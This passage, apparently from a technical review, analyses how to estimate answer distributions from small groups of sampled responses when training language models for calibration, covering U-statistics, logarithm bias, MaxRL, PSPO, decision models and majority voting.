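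However, this target is the same as for correctness training with a KL penalty, except that β here is the inverse of the penalty weight. It is therefore just as overconfident in the 70/30 class. To give 70/30 there, the probabilities would have to be proportional to the average reward itself, as they are under the ideal form of inverse probability scaling.

For calibration about correctness, the target t(a) would be the share of questions whose right answer is a, among those the model can't tell apart. Nobody can write this target down in advance because it depends on which questions the model can distinguish, which changes during training. A labelled dataset gives only one correct answer per question.

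## Estimating a distribution from a small group of samples

A distribution-level objective needs the probability q(a) of each answer a, which training has to estimate from the few responses, K, sampled for each prompt. A typical K is 16, which Kulkarni and colleagues used for their mathematics and programming problems. The simplest method, the *plug-in estimate*, replaces q(a) in the formula with X/K, where X is the number of responses that give answer a.

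The share X/K is correct on average, but a curved function of X/K, such as its square or logarithm, usually isn't. The error in that function combines noise, which varies from group to group and mostly averages out over thousands of prompts, with bias, which longer training doesn't remove because it always has the same direction.

### Counting pairs

The Brier loss and the squared error from a target both contain Σ q(a)², the probability that two samples agree. If a group of eight has six responses with answer A and two with B, the plug-in estimate of this probability is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. This is the share of agreeing pairs among all 64 ordered pairs, including the eight that pair a response with itself and so always agree. Of the other 56 pairs, 6 · 5 + 2 · 1 = 32 agree, which gives 32/56 ≈ 0.57.

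The second estimate is unbiased because each remaining pair consists of two independent samples. If the true split is 50/50, it averages exactly 0.5, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.56. The second estimate still has a standard error of about 0.09, so its value from any one group is rough.

An average over all subsets of a given size is called a *U-statistic*. Mohri and colleagues use U-statistics for higher powers of q(a), estimating q(a)^m by

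X(X − 1)…(X − m + 1) / [K(K − 1)…(K − m + 1)].

For answer A in the group of eight, the unbiased estimates are 0.54 for the square and 0.36 for the cube, compared with plug-in values of 0.56 and 0.42. No other unbiased estimate based on the count has lower variance, and the extra arithmetic takes almost no compute.

There is a strict limit to what such methods can estimate. Whatever number c_k one assigns to a count of k, the average result is

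Σ c_k · (K choose k) · q^k (1 − q)^(K−k),

which is a polynomial in q of degree at most K. Squared error, Brier loss and pass@k (for k up to K) are polynomials, so a group can estimate them without bias. Logarithms are not, and neither are the entropy and the KL divergences built from them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a similar problem. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the division stops GRPO's gradient estimate from being an exact U-statistic, although it approaches one as the group grows.

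### The bias of the logarithm

Write p̂ for the observed share X/K. Near the true value q,

ln p̂ ≈ ln q + (p̂ − q)/q − (p̂ − q)²/(2q²).

The middle term averages zero. The squared deviation averages q(1 − q)/K, so the plug-in logarithm is too low by about

(1 − q)/(2Kq).

With K = 16, this is 0.03 for an answer with a probability of 50% and 0.59 for one with a probability of 5%. The second figure is only a rough guide, because 44% of groups don't contain the answer. Its estimated probability in those groups is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

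Mohri and colleagues conclude that logarithmic rewards carry an "anti-exploration penalty". Estimating q from a small group of samples makes a reward of β ln q too low for rare answers, and they argue that training will then suppress those answers and collapse early.

The formula assumes that X is an ordinary binomial count, which can be zero. But a response receives a reward only if the model sampled it, so its answer occurs at least once in the group. The count is therefore 1 plus the number of matches among the other K − 1 responses. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proves the corresponding result for rewards that depend on how many responses in a group are correct. In the training algorithm that Mohri and colleagues propose, the count for each rewarded response also includes the response itself.

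Given that the answer was sampled, its average observed share is q + (1 − q)/K. For a 5% answer in a group of 16, that is 11%. The higher share raises the middle term of the expansion from zero to (1 − q)/(Kq), so the average becomes

ln q + (1 − q)/(Kq) − (1 − q)/(2Kq) = ln q + (1 − q)/(2Kq).

To this order, the bias is the same size as before but has the opposite sign. An exact calculation for the 5% answer gives an average of −2.32, while the true value is −3.00.

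The effect on rare answers depends on the sign of the logarithm in the reward. A reward of +ln q, which favours agreement, gives rare answers too much, while rewards for diversity or for matching a target contain −ln q and give them too little. The table shows a sampled answer with a probability of 5% and a target of 20%.

| Reward | Formula | True value | Average plug-in value, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
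| Agreement | ln q | −3.00 | −2.32 |
| Reverse KL | ln t − ln q | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Forward KL | t/q − 1 | 3.00 | 1.24 |
| Squared error | t − q | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The anti-exploration effect therefore occurs with rewards meant to spread answers out, but not with the +ln q reward that Mohri and colleagues use to explain it. Self-counting affects the squared-error reward least. It only multiplies q by 15/16, apart from adding a constant that the baseline cancels.

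Entropy estimates have the same bias. Entropy is the average of −ln q over sampled answers, so with m possible answers the plug-in estimate should be too low by about (m − 1)/(2K). *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on four question-answering datasets and found that plug-in entropy at typical sample sizes was too low compared with an estimate from 100 samples. With ten samples, a correction for unseen answers lowered the mean squared error in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

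The bias also affects evaluation. Kulkarni and colleagues calculated that a policy exactly matching a uniform target over five categories would still appear to have a Jensen–Shannon divergence from it of 0.017 with 32 samples and 0.0006 with 800. The lowest divergence from the uniform target that they logged while training on the list task was 0.026, so most of it may be estimation error.

### Rewards that a group can estimate exactly

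The simplest remedy is to leave the rewarded response out of its own count. The answer's share of the other responses, (X − 1)/(K − 1), is an unbiased estimate of q even when the answer was sampled, so it gives exact rewards for squared error. Fan uses this share to compute the advantage for the Brier objective.

Mohri and colleagues extend their alignment game to all objectives whose rewards are polynomials in q. They prove that training then has no remaining bias from the group size, but this guarantee also requires leaving the response being scored out of the count. Their estimate of q², X(X − 1)/(K(K − 1)), includes it. For a sampled answer with a probability of 5% in a group of 16, this estimate averages 0.0084, more than three times the true value of 0.0025. Counting only the other responses gives (X − 1)(X − 2)/((K − 1)(K − 2)), whose average is exactly q².

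Only the simplest case, squared-error rewards, has been tested on language models. Anschel et al. and Kulkarni et al. trained models with these rewards, but they used the plug-in share. Fan tested the exact version only in simulations. The higher-degree rewards have been studied only in theory.

### Approximating the logarithm

A logarithmic reward can't be estimated without some bias. Adding (1 − p̂)/(2Kp̂) to the plug-in value cancels the leading error for an ordinary binomial count, but Mohri and colleagues prove that this correction fails for answers with probabilities near 1/K, where the count is often zero. Adding a small constant to every count avoids the logarithm of zero but brings back an error of order 1/K. If the count includes the rewarded response, the estimate is already too high, and the first correction roughly doubles the error.

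Their own solution replaces the logarithm with a table of numbers, one for each possible count.

1. Treat the table entries c_0, …, c_K as unknowns. The average reward is then the polynomial in q given earlier.
2. Multiply the error in this average by q, because an answer affects the gradient in proportion to how often the model samples it. The target q ln q goes to zero as q does, so the infinity disappears.
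3. Choose the entries that make the largest error over all q from 0 to 1 as small as possible. A linear program does this in under a second, once for each group size.
4. During training, look up the entry for the observed count.

This is the *minimax polynomial estimator*. Its largest weighted error is of order 1/K², and Mohri and colleagues prove that no function of the count can do better.

In the smallest example, with only one other response, let the reward be c_0 if that response has a different answer and c_1 if it has the same one. With the best values, about −1.71 and 0.08, the weighted error never exceeds 0.08. For an answer with 5% probability, the average reward is −1.62, still far from the true −3.00, but the error is only 0.07 after weighting by q. The guarantee therefore limits the error in the total push on an answer, while still allowing large errors in the reward for a rare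 one. By the same measure, the plug-in logarithm's bias is at most about 0.03 with 16 samples, however rare the answer.

The example counts only the other response, but the published algorithm looks up a count that includes the rewarded response. The table's entry for zero is therefore never used, and the 1/K² guarantee doesn't apply as stated. Computing the table for K − 1 samples and looking up X − 1 would restore the guarantee.

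In slides for a workshop in June 2026, Mohri and colleagues compare the table with the plain logarithm in language-model training:

| Model | Reward estimate | GSM8K accuracy | MathQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Plain logarithm | 90.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-7B | Minimax table | 92.1% | 62.3% |
| Llama-8B | Plain logarithm | 85.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama-8B | Minimax table | 87.2% | 52.8% |

The gains on MathQA are large compared with the reported uncertainties of 0.5 to 1.4 points. But accuracy doesn't show whether the answer distribution moved closer to its target, and the size and spread of the rewards also vary across the table. The explanation in the slides is that there is less collapse, but they include no measure of collapse.

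A further version also reduces noise by setting a limit on bias and choosing the table with the smallest mean squared reward in the worst case. A looser limit allows a less noisy table, which should speed up early training but leave the policy further from the optimum. Mohri and colleagues also prove that splitting the group in two, a common way to reduce variance, gives no first-order benefit here. They have computed the trade-off between bias and noise, but the method is otherwise only theoretical.

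### A logarithmic objective that improves with more samples

For the probability p of a correct response, there is a simpler approximation. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the series

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Their method, MaxRL, averages ∇ln π(y | x) over the correct responses in a group and makes no update if there are none. They prove that this estimate is unbiased for the first K terms of the series. The practical version, which subtracts a baseline, matches the first K − 1 terms. More samples only reduce noise in ordinary correctness training, where the objective is fixed, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the logarithm.

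The average weight on a correct answer is [1 − (1 − p)^K]/p, whereas the exact logarithm would give 1/p. With K = 16 samples and p = 5%, the weight is 11.2 instead of 20. The shortfall comes entirely from groups with no correct response, because 1 − (1 − p)^K is the chance that a group contains at least one. The plug-in forward-KL reward has the same shortfall for any rare category.

For the class with five possible answers described earlier, Fan also calculated how larger groups change the best policy under the baseline version:

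| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is correct | 65% | 20% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Best policy, K = 8 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Best policy, K = 16 | 73.4% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Best policy, K = 64 | 66.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Sixteen samples are enough to keep the 8% answer but not the 5% one. The group size needed to keep an answer that is correct for a share b of the class is proportional to 1/b.

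Unlike most of these estimators, MaxRL has been tested in substantial training runs. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model on mazes with 4 to 128 samples per prompt. GRPO with 128 samples did worse than MaxRL with 16 on every pass@k they measured. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. They did not measure calibration.

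In a theoretical paper, Zheng generalizes the method to weights close to p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is ordinary correctness training and γ = 1 is MaxRL, and derives an unbiased estimator for each truncated version. Values of γ above 1 emphasize hard questions more but add noise, because they give the largest updates to groups with only one or two correct responses. Zheng argues that the best γ depends on the metric and on this noise. Calibration leaves less choice, because the only proper score among these objectives is the logarithm, which requires γ = 1 and a very large group.

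### Answers missing from the group

No estimator can directly reward an answer that isn't in the group. Lowering the probability of the answers in the group raises the probability of unsampled answers, whether they are right or wrong.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the total probability of unseen answers is the share of responses in the group whose answer occurs only once. In a group of 16 with counts of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, this is 2/16, or 12.5%. McCabe and colleagues use it to correct entropy estimates, but it doesn't identify the missing answers, so training can't use it to reinforce them.

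A group in which all responses have the same answer gives no signal once GRPO subtracts the group average. If A has a probability of 90%, this happens in 19% of groups of 16. At 99%, it happens in 85%. So as the model collapses onto A, fewer groups give a signal that could reverse the collapse.

An unbiased gradient estimate remains unbiased here, because the few groups that contain B offset the many that don't. But the correction then depends on those rare groups, and a prompt that comes up only a few times in training may never produce one. If B's probability reaches zero, no group will contain B, so the correction can't happen.

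### The cost of better estimates

The direct solution is a larger group:

| Samples per prompt | Standard error of the share at q = 50% | 5% answer missing | 1% answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 points | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 12.5 points | 44% | 85% |
| 64 | 6 points | 4% | 53% |
| 256 | 3 points | under 0.01% | 8% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many samples, while halving the leading bias term takes twice as many. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so larger groups usually mean fewer prompts. In their Qwen3 runs, Tajwar and colleagues used 256 prompts per step with 16 samples each. The same 4,096 responses would cover only 64 prompts with 64 samples each. The team chose the smaller groups to stay within its compute limits.

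Pooling counts across prompts requires no extra samples. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a version that counts categories over a whole batch. With 64 prompts and 16 samples each, a category with a probability of 2% would appear about 20 times. This suits a target such as an even mix of programming languages over the whole dataset. It doesn't work for the answers to individual questions, because answers of "42" to two different problems are unrelated.

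Pooling over paraphrases stays closer to the individual question. One algorithm in the slides by Mohri and colleagues samples K responses to a prompt and K more to a paraphrase, then combines the answers. This doubles the sampling for each question and assumes that the wording doesn't change the answer distribution. If it does, the pooled share of an answer is the average of its shares under the two wordings. Reusing counts from earlier in training would save samples, but Mohri and colleagues note that reasoning datasets seldom repeat a prompt often enough. The policy also changes between repetitions, so old counts come from an earlier version of the model.

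Another option is to use the model's probabilities directly. McCabe and colleagues describe a method that adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses that give the same answer, then divides by the total for all sampled responses. This works for short answers, where a few strings hold most of the probability. But each long chain of reasoning has a tiny probability, and small differences per token add up. If the log-probabilities of two long responses differ by 5, the more likely one gets 99% of the weight, even if their answers are equally common.

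For reasoning models, one can instead compute the probability of each candidate answer after every sampled chain of reasoning and average over the chains. This estimate of q(a) is unbiased, and it is above zero even for an answer that no response gave. It requires extra computation for each candidate and chain, but no new chains. But the gain is likely to be small, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. Yaldiz and colleagues found that at least 94.6% of responses had a final-token probability above 0.99, so the averaged probabilities would be almost the same as the counts.

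## Scoring sampled answers as a forecast of the correct answer

Training can calibrate sampled answers without a known target distribution, because a proper scoring rule needs only outcomes to score a forecast. Fan treats the answer distribution q as the forecast and the labelled answer as the outcome.

### Correctness minus the probability of the answer

Half the Brier loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, is

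−½L = q(a*) − ½ Σ q(a)² − ½,

where a* is the correct answer. The derivative of this score with respect to q(a) is 1 − q(a) for the correct answer and −q(a) for every other answer. As with the divergences from a target, this derivative is the reward for a response with that answer:

R(y) = r(y) − q(a(y)),

which is the part of the correctness reward that uses the label. Training treats q(a(y)) as a plain number and sends no gradient through it. The formula is the squared-error reward for a target that puts 100% on the labelled answer.

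Unlike a reward for correctness alone, it distinguishes between wrong answers. Fan gives an example in which the correct answer has a probability of 15%. These are the advantages after subtracting the average reward:

| Answer | Probability | Correctness only | Correctness minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15% | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Most common wrong answer | 50% | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Each of seven rare wrong answers | 5% | −0.15 | +0.09 |

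Rare wrong answers gain probability for a while, because one wrong answer at 50% adds ten times as much to the Brier loss as ten wrong answers at 5% each. For the same reason, a group in which every response is wrong still provides a training signal, as long as their answers differ. In that case, training moves probability away from the most common mistake, though the reward doesn't indicate which answer is right.

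In the 70/30 class, as shown earlier, this reward averages zero for both answers only at q(A) = 0.7. At q(A) = 0.9 it averages −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B, so training shifts probability towards B. At q(A) = 0.5 the signs are reversed, and training shifts probability towards A.

The average push on the log-odds of A is 2q(1 − q)(0.7 − q), where q is q(A). Supervised training on the correct answers gives a push of 0.7 − q. Both move q toward 0.7, but the extra factor 2q(1 − q) makes the sampled version slow when q is near 0 or 1. At q = 0.99, its push is about fifty times weaker than the supervised one. The reward is therefore much better at keeping a spread-out policy calibrated than at repairing one that has already collapsed onto one answer.

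### Why one label per question is enough

Each label is a single answer, so the Brier score on any one question is highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. The calibrated optimum exists only because an update on one question also changes the model's answers to other questions that it treats alike. If 70 of these questions are labelled A and 30 are labelled B, the updates balance when the model gives A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%.

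*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats annotators' votes this way and defines their calibration across all questions with the same vote shares.

This training relies on the model treating similar questions alike, but a model that recognises each training question can instead give its labelled answer with certainty and get the best possible score on the training set. Its answer frequencies on new questions then depend on how it generalises, so testing whether the training worked requires held-out questions.

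Pooling also hides the source of the uncertainty. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict people's choices. A 70/30 split can come from two groups who are each confident in a different choice, or from people who share the same uncertain belief. The first case requires finding out whose perspective applies, and the second requires more evidence. Scoring one prediction against one observed choice can't distinguish them.

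The method has the model list possible beliefs, estimate how common each one is and predict the choices that follow from it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each belief produced the observed choice, and this probability weights that belief's logarithmic score. On a synthetic image task with known beliefs, the method recovered the belief groups more accurately than baselines trained with belief labels.

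### Proper scoring policy optimization

Fan's algorithm, *proper scoring policy optimization* (PSPO), estimates q from the G responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. For response i, s_i is the share of the other G − 1 responses that give the same answer. Because s_i excludes response i itself, r_i − s_i is an unbiased estimate of the reward.

The usual next step, subtracting the group's mean reward, brings some of the sharpening back. The correctness of response i enters that mean once. Its agreement with other responses enters twice, through its own share and through theirs. Subtracting the mean therefore scales the correctness part of the expected update by (G − 1)/G, but the penalty on agreement by (G − 2)/G. The penalty is now too small, which has the same effect as adding a sharpening term with weight 1/(G − 1). The bias moves the best policy in the 70/30 class:

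| Responses per group | Best q(A) with the ordinary group mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 16 | 71% |

PSPO corrects for this by scaling the two parts separately:

A_i = G/(G − 1) · (r_i − r̄) − G/(G − 2) · (s_i − s̄),

where r̄ and s̄ are the group averages. Fan proves that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for every group of three or more.

Take a group of eight with six responses A and two B, where B is correct. Then r̄ = 0.25. Each A agrees with five of the seven other responses, so its share is 0.71, and each B agrees with one, for a share of 0.14. The average share is 0.57. A response with answer B gets

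8/7 · 0.75 − 8/6 · (0.14 − 0.57) = 0.86 + 0.57 = 1.43,

and one with answer A gets −0.29 − 0.19 = −0.48. The table adds the case where A is correct, and the average over a class where A is correct 70% of the time.

| | A, correctness only | B, correctness only | A, PSPO | B, PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is correct | −0.29 | +0.86 | −0.48 | +1.43 |
| A is correct | +0.29 | −0.86 | +0.10 | −0.29 |
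| 70/30 average | +0.11 | −0.34 | −0.08 | +0.23 |

When A is correct, PSPO barely reinforces it because it is already common. On average, training on this group with PSPO shifts the model slightly towards B, because A makes up 75% of the sampled answers but is correct only 70% of the time. Correctness-only training shifts the model towards A regardless of A's share.

PSPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, because doing so would make the objective improper again. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes the same choice for models that state forecasts. It also omits the KL penalty, which would trade off forecast quality against closeness to the starting model.

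PSPO needs no more samples or correctness checks than GRPO, but it must sort responses into distinct answers, which is easy for multiple-choice questions or numerical results and hard for free text. Responses without a final answer all count as the same wrong answer, so a frequent formatting failure gets a large penalty. In Fan's tests, Llama-3.2-3B left out the required answer box in 38% of its responses.

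For roughly the last fifth of training, PSPO restores the sharpening term to raise the accuracy of single samples. The reward becomes r − (1 − κ)q(a), and κ rises from 0 to 1, so the stage ends as ordinary correctness training. This also gives up calibration. In the 70/30 class, the optimal q(A) is 0.5 + 0.2/(1 − κ), which reaches 100% at κ = 0.6. Fan writes that this stage keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but that can be true only if the stage ends before the model reaches the optimum. Fan also notes that someone who plans to take majority votes can skip this stage.

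### Four kinds of error in a language model

Before proposing PSPO, Fan measured which errors GRPO removes. The measurement splits the error rate of a single sample at temperature 1.0 into four parts, using the accuracy of a single sample at temperature 0.6, of a majority vote over 16 such samples, and of the best of the 16. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 steps of GRPO and tested it on MATH-500:

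| Part of the error | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower temperature removes it | pass@1 at 0.6 − pass@1 at 1.0 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote removes it | vote accuracy − pass@1 at 0.6 | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| The correct answer appears but loses the vote | pass@16 − vote accuracy | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| The correct answer never appears | 1 − pass@16 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 1 − pass@1 at 1.0 | 61.2% | 48.6% |

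All of the net improvement came from errors that a lower temperature or a vote could have removed without any training, which supports the view that GRPO mainly sharpened the distribution. The evidence that it also harmed correct minority answers is much weaker, because the increase from 15.6% to 16.8% is only six of the 500 problems. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, which is also consistent with such harm. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) cites several other studies in which correctness-only training made answers less varied and reduced the gains from repeated sampling.

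Across five models, the correct answer was not the most frequent one in 4% to 22% of problems with both right and wrong samples. Fan argues that because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, updates on the many problems where sharpening the answer distribution helps also sharpen it on the few where this hurts.

GRPO's gains had other causes too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH-500 in 25 steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the problem. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved mainly by answering before it reached the length limit.

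Fan also found that finer rewards did not fix the remaining errors. Training only on tokens where the reasoning could branch reached 59.0% on MATH-500, compared with 64.1% for GRPO. Signals such as token entropy identified the decisive steps only slightly better than chance. These results are part of Fan's case for changing the objective on answers instead.

### PSPO in simulation

Those measurements come from real language models, but all results for PSPO come from simulation. Fan used the twenty classes of problems described earlier, with five possible answers to each problem. Each class has a bias that initially puts about 72% of the probability on the usual answer, and the model can also learn from features of the individual problem. In the environment behind the earlier GRPO result, these features carry no information. In two other environments, they indicate the correct answer with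 some noise. The model learns the features as fast as the biases in one of these, and a tenth as fast in the other.

Each run had 2,000 steps with groups of eight, and the results are averages over three seeds. "Top answer" is the accuracy of always giving the most probable answer.

| Features | Training | pass@1 | Top answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GRPO | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
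| None | PSPO, no late stage | 0.466 | 0.643 | 0.903 |
| None | PSPO, full | 0.623 | 0.644 | 0.708 |
| Fast | GRPO | 0.806 | 0.822 | 0.915 |
| Fast | PSPO, no late stage | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.965 |
| Fast | PSPO, full | 0.785 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| Slow | GRPO | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.866 |
| Slow | PSPO, no late stage | 0.723 | 0.821 | 0.978 |
| Slow | PSPO, full | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.958 |

In the slow environment, PSPO without the late stage kept more answers available than GRPO, and its most probable answer was also right more often. Under GRPO, the biases concentrated on the usual answers before the model had learned the features. Among the problems where the correct answer began in the minority, 21% ended with that answer below 1% probability. The model then hardly ever sampled it, so the features that would have identified it received almost no training signal. Under PSPO without the late stage,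 the correct answer did not end below 1% on any of these problems.

The late stage needs correctness labels. When Fan replaced it with sharpening that ignores correctness, top-answer accuracy in the slow environment fell from 0.821 to 0.712. Even with labels, the late stage reduced pass@16 from 0.903 to 0.708 where the features carried no information.

Simpler methods achieve much of the gain. In the slow environment, pass@16 was 0.971 for the Brier reward with the ordinary group mean, 0.961 for MaxRL and 0.908 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. At temperature 0.6, MaxRL's single-sample accuracy was 0.794, higher than either version of PSPO. The exact correction helped more where the features were useless, raising pass@16 from 0.858 to 0.903.

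Fan chose the speed of the features and did not determine which environment large models resemble. Fan also did not report calibration error. The higher entropy and pass@16 agree with the theory, but they don't measure how closely the frequencies matched the success rates.

### Models that return option probabilities directly

A *typed decision model* makes the estimation unnecessary. It takes a text, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for every option in one pass, without writing any text. An ordinary language model can also score options by multiplying their token probabilities. But *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that those products can add up to less than one, because the model also assigns some probability to other text.

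TypeSafe AI opened early access to the first such model, Jev, on September 15, 2026. The company calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD), but according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the architecture, training data and reward are not public. In an independent test on 37 datasets, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's choice probabilities well calibrated, but the test doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

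Open models with the same interface followed within weeks and allow direct comparisons. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that one can differentiate a proper score directly when the labels are known. This has the same optimum as a policy gradient on that score and avoids sampling noise.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, ran the closest test of the reward r − q on a real model. They converted a language model with 1.4 billion parameters into a decision model that applies its layers eight times. They trained one version with 200 supervised steps, then 800 steps of reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning steps, they sampled 32 answers from the model's option probabilities and rewarded each with its correctness minus its probability. The ordinary group mean does no harm here, because the probability is known exactly and doesn't depend on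 the other samples.

Accuracy was 71.7% with reinforcement learning and 72.0% with supervised training throughout. Reinforcement learning had the lower ECE for all three seeds, and its overall ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.093 for supervised training. However, the reinforcement learning model confidently answered 21.6% of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence, compared with 17.5% for the supervised model. The supervised loss combined the Brier and logarithmic losses, so the two methods differed in their scoring rule as well as in how they computed the gradient. The comparison therefore shows that the reward works on a real model, but it does not show that sampling improves calibration.

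*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) found that a published policy-gradient recipe was 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate on biomedical decisions than supervised training with the logarithmic loss. The recipe adds random noise to the model's scores for the options, rates each noisy prediction with proper scoring rules, and shifts the model's scores towards the noise that did better than average. It also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which made its updates between 3.6 and 15 times too large. Removing this division and using a leave-one-out baseline recovered most of the lost accuracy. After temperature scaling, every objective had an ECE between 0.036 and 0.044, so none had a clear advantage in calibration.

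Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *UniJev*, continued training one supervised model with five reinforcement learning recipes. Accuracy on text, images and video changed by between −1.4 and +0.9 points. Four recipes made calibration on images and video worse. GRPO, for example, raised ECE on images from 0.060 to 0.114. The fifth, which differentiates a Brier score directly through the probabilities, lowered ECE on images to 0.025.

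One of the four harmful recipes combines correctness with a Brier term, as RLCR does. This is safe for a stated confidence, because the correctness term acts on the answer and the Brier term acts on a separate number. When both terms act on the same probabilities, the combined score is not proper. In the 70/30 class, correctness minus the full Brier loss is highest at q(A) = 0.8 rather than 0.7. This may explain part of the overconfidence, though that recipe differs from the others in several ways.

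Wang and colleagues propose a supervised remedy that explicitly pools labels. If 15 of 20 answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, all 20 get a target confidence of 0.75. This lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's ECE on images to 0.030, but ordinary supervised training with hard labels reached 0.026. The new method beat that simpler baseline only on video, with an ECE of 0.052 compared with 0.072.

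Direct scoring is therefore the better default when a model can compute its option probabilities in one pass. Sampling is needed when the answer depends on generated reasoning, which a single pass can't replace. In puzzles about chains of people who lie or tell the truth, Gan and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy fell from 100% with one step to 62.5% with three, and to chance level with six or more.

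### Does calibration make the answer worse?

A decision model's probabilities represent its beliefs, and the program that uses them picks the most probable option. A language model that answers by sampling uses the same distribution to represent its beliefs and to choose its answer. In the 70/30 class, a calibrated policy therefore has a single-sample accuracy of 58%, compared with 70% for always choosing the most probable answer.

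Sampling from a calibrated distribution instead of always giving the most frequent answer lowers accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. If the most frequent answer is right with probability b, a calibrated sample is right with probability at least b², so the loss can't exceed b − b². With only two possible answers, the limit is 12.5 points. In Fan's simulation without useful features, the loss was 18 points.

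A majority vote recovers the lost accuracy by making the choice separately from the sampling. In the 70/30 class:

| Samples in the vote | A wins the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 66% |
| 15 | 95% | 68% |
| 25 | 98% | 69% |

Most of the recovery takes about nine times the compute of a single answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general lower bound on the probability that K votes return the most frequent answer. If there are m possible answers and the most frequent one leads the next by Δ in probability, the bound is 1 − (m − 1)e^(−KΔ²/2). For 25 votes here, it is 86%, well below the exact probability of 98%.

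According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples needed for a majority vote grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. 1/Δ² is about 6 for a 70/30 split and about 600 for 52/48. But if the policy is calibrated, voting helps little in the 52/48 case, since a single sample is right about 50% of the time and the most likely answer is right 52% of the time.

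Fan's MATH-500 measurements show how much voting can improve a real model's accuracy. Before GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 51.5% of the time with one sample at temperature 0.6 and 68.0% of the time with a vote over 16 samples. After GRPO, the figures were 55.7% and 66.8%. Voting with the original model was 12.3 percentage points more accurate than taking one sample from the GRPO-trained model, but it used sixteen times as many responses.

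Lowering the temperature requires no extra samples. If the model answers with a single token, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of A from 70% to 80% and accuracy to 62%, and a temperature of 0.2 raises accuracy to 69%. Lowering the temperature is less reliable when the model reasons first, because temperature applies to each token rather than to the final answer. For example, if seven lines of reasoning with a probability of 10% each lead to A, and one with a probability of 30% leads to B, always following the most likely line gives B, even though A has a total probability of 70%. Very low temperatures can also make reasoning models repeat themselves in loops. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 73.3% of the time at a temperature of 0.6, but 61.7% of the time when it always took the most likely token.

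Neither method helps on questions where the most frequent answer is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that on such questions, the chance of a correct result approaches zero as the number of votes grows. In each of two settings, the model produced the correct answer at least once on 6.6% of all problems, but the vote selected a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science problems, and that neither agreement among samples nor token entropy identified those problems in advance.

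Such failures are compatible with calibration. If the most frequent answer is right 40% of the time, a vote lowers accuracy on the 60% of questions where that answer is wrong. But voting can't lower a calibrated policy's average accuracy, because the most frequent answer is right at least as often as a random sample. If the shares are miscalibrated, it can.

For a user who reads one response, RLCR takes less compute, because a single call gives both the most likely answer and its probability. Calibrated sampling is more useful to someone who can check many answers, for example by running programs against tests, because it keeps producing less likely answers.

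## Grouping free-text responses by meaning

Frequency-based rewards depend on the share of responses that give the same answer. When answers are numbers or option letters, a program can compute that share by comparing strings. In free text, the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", so training needs a rule for deciding which responses give the same answer.

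The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt.
2. Compare them in pairs and decide whether each pair means the same thing.
3. Put equivalent responses into one group, or cluster.
4. Count the responses in each group. Their shares estimate the answer distribution q.

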